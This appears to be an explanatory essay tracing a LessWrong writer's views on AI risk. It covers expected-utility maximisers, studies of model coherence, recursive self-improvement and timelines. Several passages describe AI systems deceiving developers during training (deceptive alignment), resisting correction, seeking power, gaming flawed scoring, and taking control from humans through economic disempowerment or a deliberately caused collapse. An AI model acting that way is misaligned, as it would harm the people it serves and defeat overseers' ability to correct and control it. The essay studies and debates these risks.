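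A longer reply to the March post claimed that a single strongly coherent system would be enough to cause a catastrophe. The commenter expected that if something kills us, it will be a strongly coherent agent that maximises expected utility. They conceded that strong coherence might be unnatural for much of current deep learning, but thought one or two clever tricks could produce such an agent from existing methods. They compared waiting to see one before working on the problem to waiting for a rocket to reach space before working out how to steer it. They thought weakly coherent AI might take 20 to 40 years to disempower humanity through the economy, and that somebody would find the trick about five years into that process.

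The same reply answered DragonGod's question about why humans and animals aren't strongly coherent. On this account, evolution adapted them to their local environments, and the shortest path from there to a strongly coherent agent is for one species to develop industry, as humans were the first to do, and then build one.

DragonGod answered that the possibility of a maximiser doesn't show that one will appear. That is correct, and the objector offered little evidence for the clever trick, partly because they thought it dangerous to explain. But the answer is incomplete. Even if intelligent systems don't usually become maximisers, one exception could cause the disaster, so DragonGod would also need to show that exceptions are very unlikely or that other systems could contain them.

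### Whether anyone was arguing from maximisers

Several people who replied to the December post thought it attacked a position few still held. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, agreed with all of it and said that expected-utility maximisers were neither the real threat nor a great model of dangerous AI. Wei Dai, who first proposed updateless decision theory, mentioned sometimes using the phrase as shorthand for something else, such as how a superintelligence would decide once it no longer wanted to change itself, but found no instance of this when searching their own LessWrong writing. Dai also asked whether anyone had recently discussed expected-utility maximisation in connection with AI risk.

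DragonGod's example was a tweet in which Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute asked readers to imagine an AI whose only goal was to maximise the number of granite spheres. A commenter replied that the tweet's argument didn't need a true maximiser and would work just as well for an AI with 1,000 goals as alien as granite spheres, or one that worked on its spheres for one second in every five and spent the other four trying not to be turned off. DragonGod accepted that they had probably read the tweet unfairly, but still thought the complaint could stand by itself. Another reader added that people who think an AI would have 1,000 goals should say so and stop using examples with one.

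When a reader of the March post asked for examples of arguments that assume strong coherence, DragonGod named deceptive alignment, in which an AI behaves well during training to protect a different goal, and the failures that writers predict for utility maximisers. They didn't link to any particular argument, and said that replying was taking a lot of effort. But the reply about the clever trick shows that the view had at least one sincere defender in 2023.

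Others defended maximisers as a theoretical tool. Thomas Kwa said the field emphasised them because it has no good formal account of goal-directed systems that are weaker than maximisers. A user called TekhneMakre warned that considering a wider class of agents may make the problem harder, since one can prove less about all of them. Their main point was that a highly capable AI will be able to rewrite itself, so it helps to study a kind of agent that would choose to stay roughly as it is. An expected-utility maximiser was the least obviously unstable candidate they knew of.

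### Garrabrant's objection

Scott Garrabrant, a researcher known for work on the foundations of agency, challenged that defence in an answer to the December post. Garrabrant called the concept of expected-utility maximisation itself a theoretical mistake, which is a stronger claim than saying that humans or trained networks don't fit it. The argument concerns the independence axiom and a coin-flip bet in which a predictor pays a million dollars only to people who would have handed over 50 dollars if the coin had landed the other way.

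Before the coin lands, a policy of paying has an expected value of 0.5 × 1,000,000 − 0.5 × 50, or 499,975 dollars, and a policy of refusing has an expected value of zero. But an agent that sees it has lost, and then considers only the world it is in, refuses because it would rather lose nothing than lose 50 dollars. If it could rewrite itself before the toss, it would become an agent that pays. So an agent that stops caring about possibilities once it has ruled them out isn't stable. An updateless agent chooses its whole policy in advance and sticks to it.

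Paying is compatible with maximising expected utility, since 499,975 is more than zero. The philosopher Eric Chen asked in the comments whether updateless agents with suitably coherent preferences have utility functions after all. Garrabrant agreed that they do if those preferences satisfy independence.

An example from the economist Mark Machina shows how an updateless agent can violate independence without losing anything. A parent has one treat and two children, Abigail and Benjamin. The parent doesn't mind which child gets it, but would rather toss a coin than simply choose. An expected-utility maximiser can't have this preference, because if each outcome is worth 1, the toss is worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1 as well. The usual objection is that once the coin has picked Abigail, the parent will again prefer a toss to giving her the treat, and so would keep paying a penny for another toss.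 But an updateless parent still cares that Benjamin had a fair chance, so they give Abigail the treat and don't pay for another toss.

An agent like this could rank every gamble from best to worst and choose the policy that leads to its favourite, without violating any expected-utility axiom except independence. Garrabrant cautioned that nobody really understands decision theory yet. Asked whether trained AI systems would be updateless, Garrabrant thought they probably would not be by the time humans lose control, though systems that can inspect and modify themselves might quickly become so.

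Garrabrant's objection weakens the claim that the ideal agent maximises expected utility, but it doesn't support DragonGod's claim that real agents have malleable values. An agent with a fixed ranking of gambles could resist correction as firmly as one with a fixed utility function.

### Evidence on scale and coherence

In the March post, DragonGod asked for demonstrations of systems that become more coherent with longer training or greater scale. The three best-known attempts to study the question use "coherence" in different senses.

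Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, then a researcher at Google, ran a survey for a blog post in the same month. He asked people with scientific training to rank machine learning models, animals, humans and organisations. Some ranked them by intelligence and others by coherence. Those ranking coherence considered how well one could explain an entity's behaviour as optimising a single fixed utility function, and how far the entity was from being "a hot mess" that undermines itself. The more intelligent an entity seemed, the less coherent people judged it. They ranked a single ant among the most coherent entities and humans among the least.

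The survey measured impressions, and a commenter on DragonGod's April post explained how these could mislead. An ant seems to care only about feeding its queen, but if it is moved somewhere unfamiliar, it may just carry on with its routines, whereas a human who wants something will find another way to get it. Respondents may have been ranking how simple an entity's behaviour is, or how easily they could name its purpose.

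Mazeika and colleagues tested language models in *Utility Engineering* (2025). They asked the models to choose between pairs drawn from 500 short descriptions of outcomes, presented each pair in both orders, and fitted a utility to each outcome from the answers. If a model answered at random, a quarter of all sets of three outcomes would form a cycle (A preferred to B, B to C and C to A), because two of the eight possible answer patterns are cycles. In the largest models, fewer than 1% did. The preferences of more capable models also fit a utility function better, and the values they gave gambles were closer to the gambles' expected utility. In open-ended questions, the largest models chose the outcome with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

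This is close to what DragonGod asked for, and it counts against the idea that preferences stay disordered as models grow. Coherence here means consistency among stated preferences. However, it is hard to distinguish indifference from a missing preference with this method. If a model always picks whichever option comes first, its answers average out to a tie, which a utility function can represent. To find a preferential gap of the kind Thornley describes, one would have to improve one option slightly and check whether the tie remains. Choices between written descriptions also don't show that a model acts on the same ranking halfway through a programming task.

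Sohl-Dickstein returned to the subject with Alexander Hägele and others in *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026). They ran models repeatedly on the same tasks and split the errors into bias, which is the same in every run, and variance, which changes between runs. They defined incoherence as the share of error that comes from variance. In every task and frontier model they measured, failures became more incoherent as the models reasoned or acted for longer. The effect of scale depended on the experiment, but in several settings larger models were more incoherent. They concluded that future accidents are more likely to come from erratic behaviour than from steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

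Critics on LessWrong thought that the paper claimed too much. One difficulty is that incoherence is the share of error that comes from variance, so it can rise even when variance falls. Suppose a small model has 80 units of error from bias and 20 from variance, and a larger one has 10 of each. Incoherence rises from 20% to 50%, although the larger model has half the variance and a fifth of the total error. The measure is also weak evidence of what a system is trying to do. A chess player who wants only to win will still blunder in different ways in different games, and more often in long and difficult ones.

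## Which AI risks DragonGod still took seriously

DragonGod still worried about AI despite the weaknesses of the expected-utility picture. The December 2022 post ends with a list of dangers that would remain even if nobody built a maximiser, and DragonGod still planned to work on preventing an existential catastrophe. They also thought weak arguments do harm, because someone who recognises that one is weak may reasonably become more sceptical of the whole case.

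### Dangers that don't need a maximiser

The first risk DragonGod still took seriously was instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different goals have reasons to pursue the same intermediate aims. Someone who wants to found a hospital and someone who wants to win an election both need money and allies, although neither maximises a fixed utility function. DragonGod expected this convergence in any AI that pursues goals.

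They also expected selection to favour AI systems that seek power. Such systems would often be more useful to their owners, some people want power for themselves, and a system that promotes itself will tend to spread. Suppose two AI systems each run an online business. One asks its owner before taking on new contracts and grows by 5% a month, while the other expands whenever it can and grows by 10%. If the businesses start at the same size, the second will be about 16 times as large as the first after five years.

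Competition could also produce results that nobody wants. Firms might all prefer to keep people in charge of their decisions, but each might hand those decisions to AI because its rivals have. DragonGod thought such competition could turn a world of many powerful actors into a dystopia, or that AI systems could outcompete humans until humans slowly died out. DragonGod didn't expect extinction in the near term, and saw the immediate danger as disempowerment, in which people survive but lose control of their future.

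By March 2023 DragonGod, who had relied on instrumental convergence three months earlier, was saying that it needed rethinking. Some of it should still hold if goals are malleable rather than fixed. A student who may become either a doctor or a musician has reason to save money in both cases, but much less reason to make sure that their present taste for music never fades. Protecting one's goals from change is one of the aims that writers on AI risk usually derive from instrumental convergence. This problem affects the argument from selection less, since that argument depends on which systems spread and not on what each system has reason to do.

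### Incentives and selection

In *Incentives and Selection* (2023), DragonGod complained that arguments about AI risk often show that something could happen and then treat it as likely. They wrote the piece quickly, originally as a Twitter thread. In their view, someone who claims that an AI can do X should also show that doing X would benefit the AI, and someone who claims that an AI can have property Y should also show that ordinary training selects for Y.

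DragonGod's first example was an AI that kills everyone in a single event, such as a nuclear war. They thought this would be like burning a huge pile of wealth, because the AI could buy more than 99% of valuable goods and services more cheaply than it could make them. Buying can be cheaper even if the AI is better than people at everything. Suppose that in an hour an AI can make 100 circuit boards or 100 meals, and a person can make 1 board or 10 meals. The AI gives up one board for each meal it makes, while the person gives up only a tenth of a board. If the AI trades the person half a board for each meal, both gain.

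But gains from trade don't guarantee that people can live on what they earn. If the land and electricity that keep a person alive would be worth more to a data centre, the person may be unable to afford them. DragonGod accepted something like this in a footnote. They expected that if AI alignment failed, extinction would take a long time, as the economy became less and less hospitable to biological humans. So their argument is against sudden extermination and doesn't rule out slow extinction.

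Vladimir Nesov, a frequent commenter on LessWrong, suggested why an AI might cause a collapse. If it could survive, it would be rid of rival AIs and perhaps its own developers, and could have the whole future instead of a share of it. For example, if the AI values the present economy at 1 and control of the future at 1,000, then raising its chance of control from 10% to 12% has an expected gain of 20. The collapse would lose it at most 1.

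DragonGod replied that this assumed a single dominant AI which no longer needed human infrastructure and had pulled ahead very fast, and called these assumptions "between wrong and very wrong". Nesov answered that a collapse would be most useful to an AI that was not yet dominant. It could secure a few small data centres, bring down everything else, and hire people to do physical work while it slowly improved. Another commenter, Ben Amitay, pointed out that an AI able to do this would have easier options, such as restricting people's access to computers or persuading them to work for it, and that chaos isn't the same as extinction.

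Nesov's scenario includes the incentive DragonGod demanded. It also requires an AI to remain slightly better than humans for long enough to make plans around it. Nesov acknowledged that this range is narrow, but he thought language models were unusually likely to fall within it.

The post's other example was deceptive alignment. DragonGod understood why a sophisticated misaligned system would have reason to deceive its developers, but not why training would produce such a system. The system would have to learn the training objective while wanting something else. It would also have to realise that it was in training, work out how its behaviour affected the changes training made to it, and care about what happened after the current task. The commenter DavidW added that it would have to develop its long-term goal and this awareness by about the time it understood the training objective, and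 thought this very unlikely.

DragonGod compared the case with human evolution. People failed through goal misgeneralisation, in which a goal that worked in training leads to different outcomes in new conditions. A taste for sugar helped people find ripe fruit and now leads them to fizzy drinks. This did not involve deception, because people understood what evolution selects for only long after they had left the conditions they evolved in.

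The comparison is weaker for language models, which can learn about machine learning before developers start to shape their behaviour. DragonGod noted in the same post that these models seemed to be the AI systems most aware of their own situation. An AI may therefore develop this awareness early, although humans developed it late. DragonGod asked for an intuitive explanation of how a language model's later training might select for deception, and said they might not understand machine learning well enough.

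### Human values and human autonomy

Two posts from no later than early January 2023 show how hope and pessimism sat side by side in DragonGod's thinking. The hopeful one, "Are Values Robust?", asks how precisely an AI would have to learn human values for the result to be acceptable. DragonGod's hypothesis has three conditions:

- There is a special subset of human values, roughly the benevolent ones, with a broad region of similar values around it.
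- The subset is a natural concept, which most learning methods capable of understanding the world would tend to find.
- Everything in the region is a suitable target for a powerful AI to optimise, at the least without causing an existential catastrophe.

If all three hold strongly, developers could miss the exact target and still get a good outcome. DragonGod thought that if values aren't robust enough, learning them from human feedback might not work at all. DragonGod asked readers for evidence on both sides and didn't claim that the hypothesis is true.

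One reader thought there probably were such regions around most good sets of values, but saw no reason why there should be only one, and expected many bad regions as well. Picking at random from the space of possible AIs would therefore not produce a good one. DragonGod answered that the second condition makes learning different from picking at random. They also said the first condition means there is only one such subset, so any other acceptable set of values would contain it or fall within the region around it. A learning method could still find a different natural concept. For example, an AI that learns from people's ratings might learn what is good for them or what they will approve of when asked. Both are natural concepts, but they differ whenever someone can be flattered or misled. Having many regions does no harm if all the easily learned ones are good, but DragonGod's hypothesis gives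 no reason to expect that.

"Against Agents as an Approach to Aligned Transformative AI", which DragonGod wrote in a 30-minute sprint, supposes that developers have solved this problem. DragonGod argued that superhuman agents would still probably cause an existential catastrophe, though one of the better kinds, by making people obsolete. Machines would make the discoveries and inventions, and it matters to DragonGod that people make them. DragonGod did not want a godlike nanny: "I want to be a god myself goddammit." They hoped instead for superhuman systems with no will of their own, which would strengthen human thinking and let people decide how to use it.

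A reader asked why governments, which are far more capable than any citizen, don't provoke the same feeling. DragonGod said they probably identified with other humans in a way they wouldn't with machines. Someone else suggested that people could live in simulated worlds where no superintelligence existed and make discoveries there. DragonGod objected that these discoveries wouldn't be new. In practice, avoiding agents also takes extraordinary coordination, since a single laboratory could build one. Developers have since deployed agents widely, which makes DragonGod's preferred future harder to reach but doesn't affect whether it would be better.

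One post is about whether an AI could come to want what we want, and the other is about whether we would like living alongside such an AI. Because these are different questions, the two posts don't show a change of mind in either direction.

### Orthogonality and adversarial robustness

On 3 April 2023, DragonGod returned to the orthogonality thesis by sharing "Orthogonality is Expensive", an essay on Beren Millidge's site. Two months earlier, DragonGod had raised a related doubt about how demanding safety has to be. Even if the training task shapes an AI's goals as well as its abilities, as DragonGod had argued in December, those goals may still be harmful. For example, a system that becomes capable by learning to win market share may have goals that are closely connected to its training but bad for everyone else.

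The question from 9 February was whether a powerful AI's safety properties have to be adversarially robust, meaning that they hold even when something is searching for ways to break them. Computer security has to deal with attackers, but DragonGod saw no such attacker looking for weaknesses in alignment methods. DragonGod thought that if an AI is trying to defeat its own safeguards, its designers have already made a serious mistake.

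A commenter replied that the adversary is the system itself, or the search that produces it. Nobody has to be hostile. Soviet factory managers gamed their production targets because it was the easiest way to meet them, not out of hatred for the government. Suppose that one of 1,000 plans is bad but scores higher than any good plan because of a flaw in the scoring program. Someone who picks a plan at random will choose the bad one 0.1% of the time, but a planner that checks all 1,000 and takes the highest score will choose it every time.

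Another commenter thought this was a poor description of trained networks. Training greatly reduced GPT-3's prediction errors, but GPT-3 doesn't try to make its own text easier to predict. People could trick ChatGPT into behaving badly, but ChatGPT didn't search for prompts that would break it, so ordinary users rarely ran into the problem.

The two commenters were describing different kinds of system. Robustness matters more when a system searches hard for whatever scores best than when it mostly relies on learned responses. Longer reasoning at run time makes AI somewhat more like the planner that checks 1,000 plans. DragonGod wasn't confident in their view, and wrote elsewhere that adversarial robustness might be necessary.

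### Recursive self-improvement

Eliezer Yudkowsky's early account of AI risk described a "seed AI", a program that understands and rewrites its own source code, with each improvement making the next one easier. He compared this to reinvesting the interest on a bond. Suppose an AI starts with an ability of 1. After ten periods, its ability is 11 if it improves by one unit per period, about 22,000 if its rate of improvement always equals its current ability, and 36 if that rate equals the square root of its ability. Writers called an explosive rise in ability over hours or weeks "foom".

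DragonGod expected diminishing returns of some kind, as in the third case. They first set out their objections in a quickly written post, which includes a summary by ChatGPT and so dates from between the end of November 2022 and early January 2023. One objection was that human ability covers a wide range. In chess, for example, they said the champion Magnus Carlsen is closer in rating to the best program than to a median player. A reader replied that perfect play sets a ceiling in chess, but that much of the real world probably has no such ceiling.

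On 6 April 2023 DragonGod asked whether recursive self-improvement was still relevant now that AI meant deep learning. They thought it largely wasn't, because an AI can't read through and tidy up a network with trillions of parameters as it might a program. It would have to train a successor, at great expense. DragonGod expected AI to help with AI development, but only in these slower, more expensive ways. They also thought diminishing returns might be a mathematical limit that no redesign could escape, like the minimum number of comparisons needed to sort a list. They accepted that growth could still be fast if the supply of computing power grew fast enough.

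Readers pointed out that an AI can improve the code that trains it without understanding the resulting network. An improvement can also matter without changing the long-run rate of returns. A method that does the same work with a thousandth of the computing power would have the same growth curve, but would greatly increase what a laboratory could do this year. The brain learns from far less data than current networks, so large efficiency gains seem possible.

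The researcher janus, who commented on a draft, objected to DragonGod's use of scaling laws, which describe how a model's prediction error falls as developers add data and computing power. The error falls slowly, but success at tasks with many steps can rise quickly. If a model gets each step right 99% of the time, it completes a 100-step task about 37% of the time. At 99.9% per step, it succeeds about 90% of the time.

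janus also changed DragonGod's mind on one point. DragonGod had suspected that people who still expected foom were failing to update on deep learning. janus suggested that even if deep learning produces the first human-level AI, that AI might build its successors differently. DragonGod thought this sensible and softened the charge. A contributor to *Why all the fuss about recursive self-improvement?* gave a further reason to soften it. The contributor thought seed AI had been among Yudkowsky's leading guesses, but doubted that confidence in it explained why his institute had talked so much about self-improvement.

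By late 2026 there was evidence on how much AI was helping to build AI. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) discussed OpenAI's figures for its daily spending on AI per researcher, which rose from close to zero in February to about 150 dollars in June and roughly 600 by late August. Willison guessed that the jump after late July came when staff gained access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. Spending measures how much researchers use AI, but not how much faster they work.

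Two participants in the discussion under DragonGod's October 2026 post expected that within a year, barring a deliberate slowdown, some leading laboratories would have AI systems that could run useful machine-learning experiments from start to finish on their own. They disagreed sharply about how soon AI would match humans at everything, but the more sceptical of the two thought AI systems might already be running such experiments.

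DragonGod correctly expected that AI would contribute to AI progress by helping people develop new models, not by rewriting its own network. In the April 2023 discussion, they thought going from roughly human to strongly superhuman ability would take years and potentially decades, and they had cited scaling laws as significant evidence against foom. These expectations about speed are harder to judge, because the spending figures and the October forecast concern AI's part in research and don't measure how quickly models are improving as a result.

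### Superhuman agents and short timelines

DragonGod repeatedly named agents as the main danger. Before GPT-5 was released, DragonGod commented that most catastrophic risk came from superhuman agentic systems, and that the models of the time were not such systems. They wanted people who warn about AI to make this clear, since the warnings would lose credibility if the next model did no great harm. In 2025 they worried that short timelines, meaning little time before dangerous AI arrives, might make slower routes into safety research less useful.

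In late October 2026, DragonGod expected dangerously capable AI within a decade if development continued without a pause or major regulation, but had no firm view on whether it would take four years or nine. They thought the world could withstand a takeover attempt by the AI systems of that time. They expected an economy of AI systems to come next, which might take control from humans before any single system became dominant.

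This differs from DragonGod's first post on foom, which imagined many human actors, each with superhuman but narrow AI tools. In the later picture, the AI systems themselves hold most of the power. DragonGod rejects the idea of one AI ruling everything in both versions. A reader asked how an economy of AIs could be stable, since it would eventually discover a far better design. DragonGod thought specialisation and trade would keep it stable, with smarter models starting new firms.

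Readers disagreed widely about when artificial general intelligence would arrive. The user TsviBT put the chance of it arriving within five years at between 3% and 5%, while another participant put it above 90%. TsviBT argued that a skill such as mathematics combines many kinds of thinking, so a machine can prove remarkable theorems and still lack some of them. DragonGod expected further scaling to supply whatever was missing. Someone else calculated that even if production of humanoid robots doubled every year, there wouldn't be a billion of them until 2042. DragonGod replied that AI would be dangerous well before then, because it could take over the infrastructure people had already built.

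DragonGod's forecast depends on developers continuing to scale up existing methods, which takes a lot of money. DragonGod wrote that a major fall in the AI market should therefore lengthen their timelines.
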